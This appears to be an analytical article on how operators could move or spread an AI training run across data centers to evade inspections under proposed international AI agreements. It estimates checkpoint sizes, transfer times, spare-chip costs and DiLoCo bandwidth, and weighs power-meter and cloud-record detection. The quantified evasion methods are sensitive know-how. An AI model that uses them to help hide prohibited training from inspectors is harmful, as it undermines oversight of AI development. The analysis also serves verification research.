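# Moving an AI training run between data centers to evade site inspections

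## What are site inspections for, and how could moving or spreading a training run get around them?

A site inspection is a visit by outside officials to a data center to check that its owner respects an agreed limit on AI training. Training is the computation that turns data into an AI model, and for the largest models it takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. These chips are expensive, use a lot of power and are housed in buildings that inspectors can visit. Several researchers have therefore proposed that states could limit the training of powerful AI and check one another's compliance through site inspections, roughly as they have done with missiles. However, the limit applies to a computation, which can be moved out of the inspected building.

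Suppose a company has reported one of its data centers to the inspecting body, making it a declared site. The inspectors name it for a visit, wait out the notice period (the time between naming a site and entering it), and go in. They find that the chips match the inventory and are all answering customers' questions, which the agreement allows. Two days earlier, the same chips were halfway through a prohibited training run, but the operator stopped it, copied its state to another site and resumed it there. Alternatively, the run might be spread across five buildings, and the operator has paused only the fifth of it at this site for the day. In both cases, the inspectors can accurately report that they found no violation at the site while the prohibited run continues elsewhere.

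A data center used for training can easily look innocent because most chips that run finished models, work known as inference, can also train new ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, considers this problem in its *Summary* of ways to verify agreements on AI. MIRI imagines an operator who insists that the chips are used only for inference, and concludes that states would need some way to test the claim.

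### What an agreement would limit, and what inspectors would look for

The limits usually proposed for an agreement are on the size of a training run, measured in total arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the size of a data center or cluster of chips. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) say a verifier would have to detect both unauthorized training runs, such as one above a FLOP ceiling, and unauthorized data centers, such as one with more computing capacity than the agreement permits. The inspectors they describe would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, add up the site's capacity, look for signs of tampering, and examine records of large training runs and activity logs kept by the chips.

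Those logs matter because an inventory shows what hardware is at a site today, not whether a prohibited run used it last week. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that inspections would probably need chips with some form of activity log to detect unauthorized training at all, and they list doctored logs among the ways to defeat a visit. They also allow for periodic inspections, short-notice inspections prompted by suspicion (challenge inspections), and inspectors stationed permanently at a site. The company in the example above exploits temporary visits.

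Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification differently in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND. Verifiers must check that the declared uses of AI chips are what the operator claims and that they follow the rules. They must also rule out undeclared uses by accounting for everything that known data centers do and establishing that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. A visit to one site can help check declarations and account for that site's activity, but it cannot establish what happens at other sites.

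Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. None of these is a site visit as such, although several would need physical access. Their proposal covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips for several months, and they acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technical devices.

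*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that shows how the limits might fit together. The draft gives the United States and China the leading role. It states chip numbers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same computing capacity.

| Object of the rule | Threshold | Rule in the draft |
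|---|---|---|
| A training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| A training run | Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors at the site, monitoring |
| Chips in one place or one network | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Permitted only at declared, monitored sites |
| A planned transfer of AI chips | Any | 14 days' notice and prior approval |

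The ban would already cover existing models such as DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The chip threshold follows from the FLOP thresholds. An H100 that works in 8-bit precision at half its peak speed performs about 10^15 operations a second. The owner of an undeclared set of sixteen, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could therefore reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24, which is impractically long.

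This reasoning holds for sixteen chips working alone. But if their owner could pool eight such sets without loss, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in three months.

Scher and colleagues have drafted legal rules against this move. Under their definition, chips form a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work jointly over any network. The current text also counts the chips' memory, an addition aimed at dispersed training. Owners may not rotate small sets of chips among sites to defeat monitoring, and the draft restricts research into training methods that would make unmonitored facilities sufficient. It provides for continuous verification at declared sites, which could include resident inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. Where no method gives enough assurance, the chips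 must stay switched off. Pooling eight undeclared sets of chips would therefore be illegal, but the definition does not ensure that anyone would notice.

### What a training run consists of

A model is stored as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The example used here is a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), for a total of two terabytes. The model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every piece of text, and it completes one training step every ten seconds, or 8,640 steps a day.

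In a training step, the chips feed a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, and compute a gradient. The gradient holds one number for each parameter, the rate at which the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training algorithm then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. In this example the gradient fills another two terabytes at 16 bits per number, and the chips discard it after use. From step to step, the algorithm keeps the optimizer state, a set of running averages for each parameter that it needs to continue smoothly.

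A checkpoint consists of the weights, the optimizer state and the run's position in the data. For the example model, the weights take up two terabytes and the full checkpoint several times that. Operators routinely save checkpoints because some chips in a cluster of thousands will fail. Any other adequate set of chips can continue the run from a checkpoint, given the training code and the data, and moving to a different building doesn't affect the model.

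No single chip could train this model, because the weights alone would fill the memory of 25 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips, and two ways of doing so matter here. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes data parallelism as training several copies of the model concurrently, each on its own subset of the data, and then combining what they have learned. Each copy is called a replica, and the exchange between them is called synchronization. In the traditional form, the replicas average their gradients at every step, so they all make the same update and remain identical. Pipeline parallelism needs only one copy of the model, with its layers split among groups of chips. One group holds the first layers, another holds the next layers, and so on. Each group passes its intermediate results to the next, and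 gradients pass back in the opposite direction.

An operator who wants to place groups of chips far apart has to consider what data they would exchange. Replicas exchange data as large as the model itself, but the operator can choose how often they do so. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo make these exchanges less frequent, and Kryś and colleagues report that they often cut the intensity of synchronization by a factor as high as 500. Pipeline stages send less data at a time, but they send it within every training step, and each stage has to wait for its neighbor. Kryś and colleagues leave open whether comparable savings are possible for pipelines.

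### Moving a run, and spreading it

Relocation means stopping a run at one site and continuing it from a checkpoint at another. The whole run is always at one site, and the evader hopes the inspectors will be at a different one. The run must pause during the move, and the example run loses 360 steps for every hour it is paused. The evader also needs a second site with enough suitable chips that are idle or can be freed from other work at short notice.

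Moving a run to evade inspection also assumes that inspectors are present only some of the time. Under continuous verification of the kind Scher and colleagues propose, a run that moved to another declared site would still be monitored there. Moving would help only if the new site were undeclared or had weaker monitoring.

Dispersal means training one model at several sites at the same time, and how much it hinders inspection depends a good deal on the sites. If the sites are few, large and all declared, an inspector who finds them training together has not found anything irregular in itself, because developers already work this way for an ordinary commercial reason. They need more electricity than one location can easily supply. Kryś and colleagues cite GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across more than one data center. The largest runs drew well above 100 megawatts in 2025, and projections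 for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more.

An operator can exceed a compute limit by splitting a training run across sites that each stay under it. Suppose five sites each report a separate run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the threshold for the draft agreement's ban. If the five runs are really replicas of one model, they total 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the operator has broken the ban. Kryś and colleagues call this kind of splitting "compute structuring". They have in mind a developer who divides a run among several cloud providers, and they expect detection to be difficult unless the providers share information.

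If a training run is spread across many small undeclared sites, inspectors don't know where to go. Scher and colleagues judge that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Wasil and colleagues say one of the main weaknesses of satellite images and other remote methods is that they can miss computing capacity spread over smaller sites. MIRI acknowledges that inspections may make this problem worse, because closer monitoring of large data centers gives cheaters a stronger reason to use small ones.

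Kryś and colleagues also distinguish training runs by who operates them. They reserve "distributed training" for runs across physically distant sites that one central entity coordinates, such as GPT-4.5, and use "decentralised training" for runs in which a community contributes the chips and nobody is in charge. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet on contributed chips.

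A government or company that hides a run from inspectors directs that run itself, so the run counts as distributed training even if it uses hundreds of small sites. A treaty between states handles decentralised training badly, because there may be no owner to declare a site or answer for a breach. By mid-2025, decentralised training was still some way from the frontier. No protocol was fully decentralised, and the models that startups had trained across continents had around 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of the number in the example.

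Researchers disagree about how much this should worry a verifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the most pessimistic forecast, that the physical detectability of frontier training could erode within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic. They argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power but does not reduce the amount they need. The two positions are compatible, because a developer who no longer needs one enormous building still needs the chips that would have filled it, which someone had to make and sell.

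### The legal position in late 2026

No inspection regime of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist, and the diplomacy of autumn 2026 has not come close to creating it.

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The plans included a channel for warnings about dangerous AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to arrange such notifications, but not comprehensive governance of AI. One of them, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, thought the September summit's modest results might already be near the most the relationship would allow.

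Later announcements support him so far. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he spoke of incident warnings and of sharing good practice in testing models before release. President Trump and President Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of their content, timing or application. None of these announcements provides for a cap on training or for inspectors in data centers. The two presidents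 expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

The nearest thing to a data center threshold in that season's news is a national export rule. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, which relays a TechCrunch report from November, describes planned American licenses for chips going to foreign data centers that could serve companies from China and other restricted countries. Exporters and operators would have to determine who owns and controls their customers. The rule would apply at capacities of about 750 H100s or more, roughly 47 times the level at which the draft agreement would require a cluster to be at a declared site.

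## What does it take to carry a run from one data center to another?

To move a run, an operator has to get its checkpoint to a second site and have enough chips there to continue. The transfer time depends on the checkpoint's file size and the line speed. The chips cost far more than the transfer, and outsiders are more likely to notice them.

### How large the checkpoint is

The example model's two terabytes of weights are the smallest part of its checkpoint. Chips compute faster with short numbers, so they use a 16-bit version of each weight. But the usual 16-bit format holds only two or three significant digits, so rounding would often erase the small correction from a single training step. The training software therefore also keeps a 32-bit (four-byte) copy of every weight and applies the corrections to that copy. The optimizer state takes another eight bytes per weight. Adam, a widely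 used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, normally at four bytes each.

That makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for the example. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on a tool for shrinking checkpoints, likewise puts a full checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a checkpoint of about 2.0 terabytes for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. The step counters, the position in the data, the state of the random-number generator and the configuration make up less than a ten-thousandth of it. The checkpoint takes only 12 bytes per parameter because it leaves out the 16-bit weights, which the Olmo-core training software can rebuild from the 32-bit copy. The ratio of checkpoint size to the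 size of the 16-bit weights varies with the setup. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), which describes a reinforcement-learning system, reports 923 gigabytes for a checkpoint that can resume training and about 225 gigabytes for the 16-bit weights alone.

Adding chips doesn't make the checkpoint larger. *Green Distributed AI Training* (Tomei, Mayer et al., 2025) points out that one copy is enough for all replicas that synchronize at every step.

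Developers can also shrink the optimizer state, and they have reason to do so regardless of inspections, because it occupies expensive memory on the chips. DeepSeek's engineers trained DeepSeek-V3 with both running averages stored in 16 bits and the weights kept in 32, and they observed no loss of performance, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). This takes 10 bytes per parameter, or 8 without the additional 16-bit copy of the weights. At 8 bytes, a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would take up 5.4 terabytes instead of 9.4, and the example's checkpoint would shrink from 14 terabytes to 8.

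Further savings are possible but less well established. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes storing each average in one byte, and *M+Adam* (2026) lists a variant that stores every number in 16 bits, for a total of 6 bytes per parameter. In *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (2026), a more compact encoding of the averages roughly halved the size of whole checkpoints, but the two models tested were thousands of times smaller than the example.

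An operator could cut the transfer by six-sevenths by sending only the two terabytes of 16-bit weights. Training could restart from them, but the operator would risk losing progress. *LLMTailor* warns that a restart without the optimizer state can produce large spikes in the error or erratic updates.

### How long the copy takes

Fourteen terabytes is 112 trillion bits. The table shows how long they take to send at a line's full speed, with the 8-terabyte version for comparison. The last column shows how many training steps the example run would miss if it paused for the whole 14-terabyte transfer.

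| Line speed | 14 TB | 8 TB | Steps missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 13 days | 7.4 days | 112,000 |
| 1 Gbit/s | 31 hours | 18 hours | 11,200 |
| 10 Gbit/s | 3.1 hours | 1.8 hours | 1,120 |
| 100 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 11 minutes | 112 |
| 400 Gbit/s | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 28 |

The slowest connection in the table is still faster than an ordinary household's. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites average upload speeds of 57 Mbit/s in the United States and 47 Mbit/s in China, at which the transfer would take 23 and 28 days respectively. The fastest connection in the table matches those between servers inside a modern data center, which Rahman puts at 400 Gbit/s or more.

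Actual transfers are slower because other traffic shares the line, the transmission protocol uses some of the capacity, and the storage at either end may not keep up. *FlashNext-RL* reports saving its 923-gigabyte checkpoint in 71 seconds, an average of 13 gigabytes a second. Storage of that speed could just about fill a 100 Gbit/s line, but not a 400 Gbit/s one. The estimates below assume that an operator achieves half the line's rated speed, which doubles the times in the table.

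A slow line doesn't rule out a move, because the 14-terabyte checkpoint fits on a few drives that one person can carry. If the drives together read and write 8 gigabytes a second, copying the checkpoint onto them takes about half an hour, and copying it off takes the same. With a four-hour journey, the move takes about five hours, as long as it would over a line that sustains 6.2 Gbit/s. Capping a data center's bandwidth would therefore do little to stop relocation between sites within a few hours' drive of each other.

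The operator can also send checkpoints before anyone announces an inspection. This is ordinary practice, since a remote copy protects against equipment failure and frees local storage. *Compass* (2024) describes a language model for South-East Asia whose developers saved it every 1,500 steps, sent the files to a remote repository and deleted the local ones. They needed the copies because their system rebooted at least 20 times during training. The example run completes 1,500 steps in a little over four hours, so a steady 7.5 Gbit/s would be enough to send 14 terabytes each time.

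But a copy soon falls behind the run. Each one takes 6.2 hours to arrive on a 10 Gbit/s line at half speed. If the operator sends copies back to back, the newest complete copy at the second site is always between 6.2 and 12.4 hours old, and a run that restarts from it has to repeat those hours. Stopping the run and waiting for a fresh copy would lose only the 6.2 hours of the transfer, but using the older copy lets the operator clear the first site immediately.

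Smaller updates would keep the remote copy more current. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes software that saves a few of the model's layers at a time, and its average save was up to 6.6 times smaller than with an earlier method. Those tests covered post-training, the later phase in which developers refine an existing model. The main phase of training changes the whole model much more, so it may not allow the same reduction.

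### What must be ready at the other end

The training data takes up more space than the checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, which take up 59 terabytes at four bytes each. However, this data doesn't change during the run, so the operator can send it weeks before the move. The second site could also receive it as training proceeds. For most of the run, DeepSeek used batches of 15,360 sequences of up to about 4,000 tokens, or 250 megabytes of text per step. Sending one such batch every ten seconds requires only 0.2 Gbit/s.

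The software causes more trouble, especially if the second site has a different number of chips. In a large run, each chip holds a slice of the model and saves only that slice. How the model is sliced depends on the equipment. DeepSeek's engineers, for instance, divided their model's layers into 16 pipeline stages on a cluster of 2,048 chips. *Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) explains that training software usually could not load the saved slices in any other arrangement. It stopped with an error because their names and shapes didn't match the ones it required.

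Lian and colleagues' software reassembles each parameter from its slices, along with its two running averages, and then cuts everything again to suit the new chips. Because every arrangement goes through the same common format, developers don't need a separate converter for each pair of arrangements. Lian and colleagues found that training continued at a new chip count without loss of quality, and developers have used the method for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and for Microsoft's Phi-3. Olmo-core saves checkpoints in a form that doesn't depend on the arrangement, but its developers have not published measurements of a restart on a different one.

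Microsoft had built a similar ability into its cloud by 2022. *Singularity* (2022) describes the company's scheduler, which can interrupt a job spread over several machines and resume it on a different number of chips, possibly in another region. Microsoft designed it to keep chips busy and to survive failures, so an evader would be using a feature that commercial operators want anyway.

Switching to a different type of chip complicates the restart further. The example's checkpoint and gradient together take up 16 terabytes of chip memory. Going by the memory sizes in Rahman's hardware list, that would fill 200 H100s, 111 of Nvidia's GH200s or 500 of Google's TPU v6e chips, and training also needs memory for intermediate results. The new chips may also not support the number format the run uses. H100s can calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers but the older A100s can't, so a run that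 relied on this format would have to continue on A100s in 16 bits and at lower speed. To move from Nvidia chips to Google's or Huawei's, the operator would also need a version of the training code that works on them, and would be wise to test it well before an inspection.

Tomei and colleagues are more doubtful about moving large runs at all. They study jobs that migrate between small data centers to follow surplus renewable power, and they consider only jobs that run on a single chip. They argue that a job whose state is spread across many chips can't be moved as a unit, and that reassembling and sending that state would be most of the work.

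This limit is reasonable for their purpose. They allow a move to take up a tenth of the period of surplus power, which in California typically lasts between 2.5 and 9.5 hours. That leaves at most 57 minutes, too little to send 14 terabytes over a 10 Gbit/s line. An evader moves far less often and can accept losing several hours, and the method of Lian and colleagues handles the reassembly. Still, the switching times given here for a trillion-parameter run are calculated, and an operator attempting such a move for the first time would probably need longer.

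### What the spare chips cost

Two hundred H100s could hold the example run in memory, but they would train it too slowly to be useful. The standard estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token. One step of the example run, with a batch the size of DeepSeek's (about 63 million tokens), therefore takes 3.8 × 10^20 operations. Finishing that step in ten seconds requires about 38,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second. With 200 H100s, it would take more than half an hour.

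Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000, then multiplies by 1.64 to include the server and by 1.23 to include the rest of the cluster, for a total of about $50,000 per installed chip. At that price, a second site able to continue the example run at full speed would need $1.9 billion of hardware, which would double the run's hardware cost if the site stood idle between inspections.

Older chips would not make the spare site cheaper. Rahman finds that the A100, at $7,000, is often the best choice for training spread over small sites, where memory is scarce. Moving a run between large sites requires computing speed instead. Matching the speed of 38,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision would take about 240,000 A100s running at 16-bit precision, at a cost of $3.4 billion.

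The operator could save money by accepting a slower run. With half the chips, the second site would make a day and a half of progress during a three-day inspection. The operator could also use a site that normally does interruptible lawful work, such as processing large batches of documents overnight. Spread over an assumed life of four years, $1.9 billion of hardware costs $1.3 million a day. If the lawful work is worth about as much as the hardware costs, using the site for the run for three days would displace about $4 million of that work.

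Data centers already mix training and inference in this way. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) presents software that moves a training job between chips within seconds, and finds it especially suited to clusters that run both kinds of work side by side. The operator in the opening example goes further by swapping the work of two sites. The training run moves to the second site and the first site serves the second's customers, so inspectors at the first site find its chips running lawful inference.

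Either way, the second site's activity changes, which can reveal the move. Some customers' work may slow down or stop. The power draw also changes, because in a conventional training run all the chips compute and exchange data in unison, so the site's consumption rises and falls with every training step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that searches for this rhythm in the readings of an ordinary power meter. It caught most long runs disguised as inference within a day. With the most successful disguise, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93% more computation.

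If the second site has such a meter, a run that stays for three days is therefore likely to be noticed before it leaves, even with no inspector in the building. Periodic visits alone don't offer this protection. The operator could choose a site the inspectors don't know about, but Scher and colleagues think that data centers with even 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, and this one would need almost four times as many.

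A developer can rent the chips instead of buying them, but this involves another company. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) examine a developer passing a half-trained model from one cloud provider to the next. They call this the most straightforward form of compute structuring because the logistics change but the technical work hardly does. They expect that providers could detect it if they pooled their records.

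### Switching time and notice

Besides the transfer, the operator has to save the final checkpoint, load it at the other end and start the chips. Restarting on the same machines takes minutes; *TrainMover* (2024) reports 221 seconds in one large test. An hour is a fair allowance for these steps if the operator has rehearsed the move and the second site clears its own work during the transfer. The table compares the totals with two illustrative notice periods, six hours and three days.

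| Connection | Total switching time | Six hours' notice | Three days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 26 days | Too slow | Too slow |
| 1 Gbit/s | 63 hours | Too slow | Just fits |
| 10 Gbit/s | 7 hours | Just too slow | Fits |
| Drives, four-hour journey | 6 hours | Just fits | Fits |
| 100 Gbit/s | 1.6 hours | Fits | Fits |

The notice period limits only the time for moving the checkpoint out of the first site, because the run can restart at the second site during the inspection. An operator with an older copy at the second site can restart from it without waiting for the transfer, losing at most half a day of training with a 10 Gbit/s connection and up to five days with a 1 Gbit/s connection. Shortening the notice from days to hours sets the evader back further with each move, but it prevents a move only if the run has no recent copy elsewhere and the connection is slow.

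The run loses more training time as visits become more frequent. If each move interrupts it for seven hours, it loses 4% of its training time with weekly visits and would lose nearly 30% with daily ones. If inspectors entered both sites on the same day, the operator would need a third site.

The operator could also avoid the expense of a second site by saving the checkpoint, stopping the run, and resuming it at the same site after the inspectors leave. A three-day visit would then delay training by three days, around 3% of a run that lasts three months. Moving the run over a 10 Gbit/s line would delay it by only seven hours, but the 65 hours gained would hardly justify keeping $1.9 billion of hardware idle. Relocation is worthwhile when inspectors stay for weeks or return often, or when the operator already owns a suitable second site and can swap the two sites' work.

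### Whether chips or bandwidth set the limit

For a move between large sites, the chips are usually harder to provide than the network line. The difference in cost is large enough that this would hold even if these estimates were far off. An hour of standstill wastes about $55,000 of the example run's hardware. A transfer over a 100 Mbit/s line at half speed would take 26 days and waste about $34 million, less than 2% of the price of the spare site. A faster line would shorten the wait, but the destination would still need 38,000 chips.

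As models grow, the number of chips a run needs grows faster than the size of its checkpoint. Doubling the parameters doubles the size of the checkpoint. But developers who follow the usual rule for efficient training also double the amount of training text, so the run needs four times as many operations, and four times as many chips to finish in the same period.

Bandwidth can matter more at small sites. Rahman considers sites that each have 16 H100s and hold a model of 91 billion parameters. A spare set of chips costs about $800,000. A checkpoint of the model is about 1.3 terabytes, which takes 50 hours to send at the average American upload speed. A day's notice could therefore catch an operator who relied on the internet connection, though carrying the checkpoint by car on a single drive would still be fast enough.

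The largest cloud companies are a different kind of exception. They already own several large enough sites connected by fast lines, so neither chips nor bandwidth would prevent a move. But they would have to interrupt or reroute many customers' work at short notice without leaving signs in the second site's power readings, in its service records or among its staff.

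## How much bandwidth does training at several sites at once need?

A training run dispersed across several sites needs network links between them for as long as it lasts, because its replicas have to keep combining their updates, whereas a run that moves needs a link between two sites for a few hours. The bandwidth a dispersed run needs depends mainly on how often the replicas combine updates. For the example model, it ranges from more than a terabit per second in ordinary training to a few gigabits per second or less with low-communication methods.

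### Exchanging gradients at every step

Suppose the example run has one replica at each of two sites. In ordinary synchronous training, the replicas exchange their two-terabyte gradients at every step. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so sending one gradient every ten seconds requires 1.6 Tbit/s in each direction.

In practice the line has to be faster than 1.6 Tbit/s, because the chips can't begin the next step until the averaged gradients arrive. If the transfer started only after the chips finished computing, a 1.6 Tbit/s line would add ten seconds of waiting to every ten seconds of computing. Limiting the delay to 5% would take 32 Tbit/s. The sites can start sending the gradients for some layers while the chips are still working on others, so the actual requirement is between those two figures.

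The public internet is far too slow for training at several sites at once. Epoch AI calculates in its October 2025 report *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that a 10 Gbit/s business connection could transmit the gradients of a model with at most 560 million parameters in under a second. A developer therefore needs dedicated optical fiber. One pair of fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s, or 51 Tbit/s in total, which would be enough for the example run. Burying cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer at Epoch's prices, so a 1,000-kilometer line would cost around $53 million to lay, less than 3% of the price of the run's chips.

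Distance itself hardly matters. A signal in fiber takes five microseconds to travel a kilometer, so a 1,000-kilometer line delays it by five milliseconds, while a training step takes ten seconds.

Companies already train models at more than one site, although they publish few details. The news site Transformer reports in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, but could not establish how many there were or how far apart they were. Epoch AI reports that Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and suspects there were two to four. In May 2025, Nvidia tested multi-site training with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

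The evidence about OpenAI is less direct. Kryś and colleagues count GPT-4.5 as a multi-site run. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) described OpenAI's plans for training across data centers. Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft's and OpenAI's actions suggested they had worked out how to do it. He pointed to Microsoft's more than $10 billion in contracts with fiber companies. Those contracts are good evidence of intent to train across sites, but they don't show how any particular model was trained.

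Microsoft has said it wants a network for training across "multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions" (Azure is its cloud service). Epoch AI connects this plan with Fairwater, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin designed for several gigawatts of power.

Epoch's own design is much larger than anything a company has reported. It places data centers beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Together the data centers would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million chips, enough to complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in roughly 100 days. Epoch estimates this is 100 times the largest run at the time.

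The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and takes a training step every 4.8 seconds. To add less than 5% to each step, the sites must finish each exchange within a quarter of a second. This requires 6,000 Tbit/s between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Yet Epoch estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

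Epoch concludes that the design is feasible, but expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power. More sites mean more permits, more points of failure and more complicated software. Epoch adds that spreading the run over 1,000 or more sites would bring little benefit, "except perhaps for concealing them".

An operator with a few large sites could therefore split a synchronous training run between them, but the cable connecting them would be conspicuous. Construction crews, permit offices and network companies would know about it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also treat the sites as a single cluster, because its definition covers sites whose links total more than 25 Gbit/s, and the example run needs at least 64 times that.

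### How DiLoCo works

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for "distributed low-communication", proposed a way for replicas to train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, adapted it from federated learning, a family of methods for training a model on data that stays on people's own devices.

Let W be the weights that all sites share at the start of a round, M the number of replicas, and H the number of training steps between exchanges. Each round then has five stages:

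1. Every site copies the shared weights, so replica m starts with W_m = W.
2. Every site trains its replica for H ordinary steps on its own share of the data. During this time, the sites exchange nothing.
3. Every site subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δ_m = W − W_m. The result is the pseudo-gradient. It has one number for each parameter, like a gradient, but records the net change over H steps.
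4. The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. The sites update the shared weights with momentum. They first add the new average to a fading record V of earlier ones, V ← μV + Δ, and then set W ← W − η(Δ + μV). The factor μ, usually 0.9, determines how slowly the record fades, and η, the outer learning rate, sets the size of the update.

For example, a single weight might start a round at 0.500. If one replica lowers it to 0.480 and the other to 0.470, the pseudo-gradients are 0.020 and 0.030, and their average is 0.025. Averaging the two replicas would give 0.475. But if earlier rounds also lowered this weight, V might stand at 0.100. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.4, V then becomes 0.115 and the weight falls to 0.449, below its value in either replica, because momentum moves a weight further when successive rounds change it in the same direction. Douillard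 and colleagues tried several rules for this last stage and found that updating without momentum performed poorly.

Each site keeps the training algorithm's running averages from one round to the next and sends only the pseudo-gradient, which for the example model is two terabytes, the same size as a gradient. With H = 100, the sites exchange it every 1,000 seconds instead of every ten, so average traffic falls from 1.6 Tbit/s to 16 Gbit/s. This is below the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s threshold, so only the treaty's broader rule about chips that work jointly over any network would apply.

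The original DiLoCo experiments used small models, with at most 400 million parameters. In the main one, eight replicas of a 150-million-parameter model trained for 64,000 steps and synchronized every 500. This run reached a perplexity of 15.02, where lower means better prediction of unseen text. A synchronous run with the same training data, computation and number of steps reached 15.30 while exchanging 500 times as much data. Another run used the same computation in eight times as many smaller steps. It reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

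All of these runs continued from a model already trained for 24,000 ordinary steps, but starting DiLoCo from random weights instead raised the perplexity by only 0.1.

### Sending the update in pieces, and in fewer bits

A line that could carry only the average of 16 Gbit/s would double the length of the run. In the original method, the sites send nothing for 100 steps and then exchange all two terabytes while their chips wait. At 16 Gbit/s the exchange would take 1,000 seconds, as long as the training between exchanges. To limit the waiting to 5% of the training time, the operator would need a 320 Gbit/s line, which would be idle for most of the run.

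Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, removed most of this waiting by changing the exchange in three ways. First, they divide the model into fragments of a few layers and synchronize these in turn. Each fragment still goes H steps between exchanges, but the traffic is spread over the whole period. Second, the chips continue training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result when it arrives. In tests, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce, by less than 0.2%. Third, the sites round each number in the pseudo-gradient to 4 bits before sending it, but add up the received numbers in 32 bits.

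Rounding to 4 bits reduces the example's two terabytes to 500 gigabytes and its average traffic to 4 Gbit/s. If the operator divides the model into 36 fragments, each is 14 gigabytes, and a 4 Gbit/s line delivers one every 28 seconds. The merged fragment is then about three steps out of date, within the researchers' recommended limit of five.

The researchers tested the full method on a model with one billion parameters and two replicas, synchronizing each fragment every 100 steps. After 25 billion tokens, the new method had exchanged 1.1 terabytes and reached a loss of 2.66, while synchronous training had exchanged 441 terabytes and reached 2.67. After 250 billion tokens, the losses were equal. The researchers estimate that over a 1 Gbit/s connection, the shorter run would take 53 minutes with the new method and 109 hours with synchronous training.

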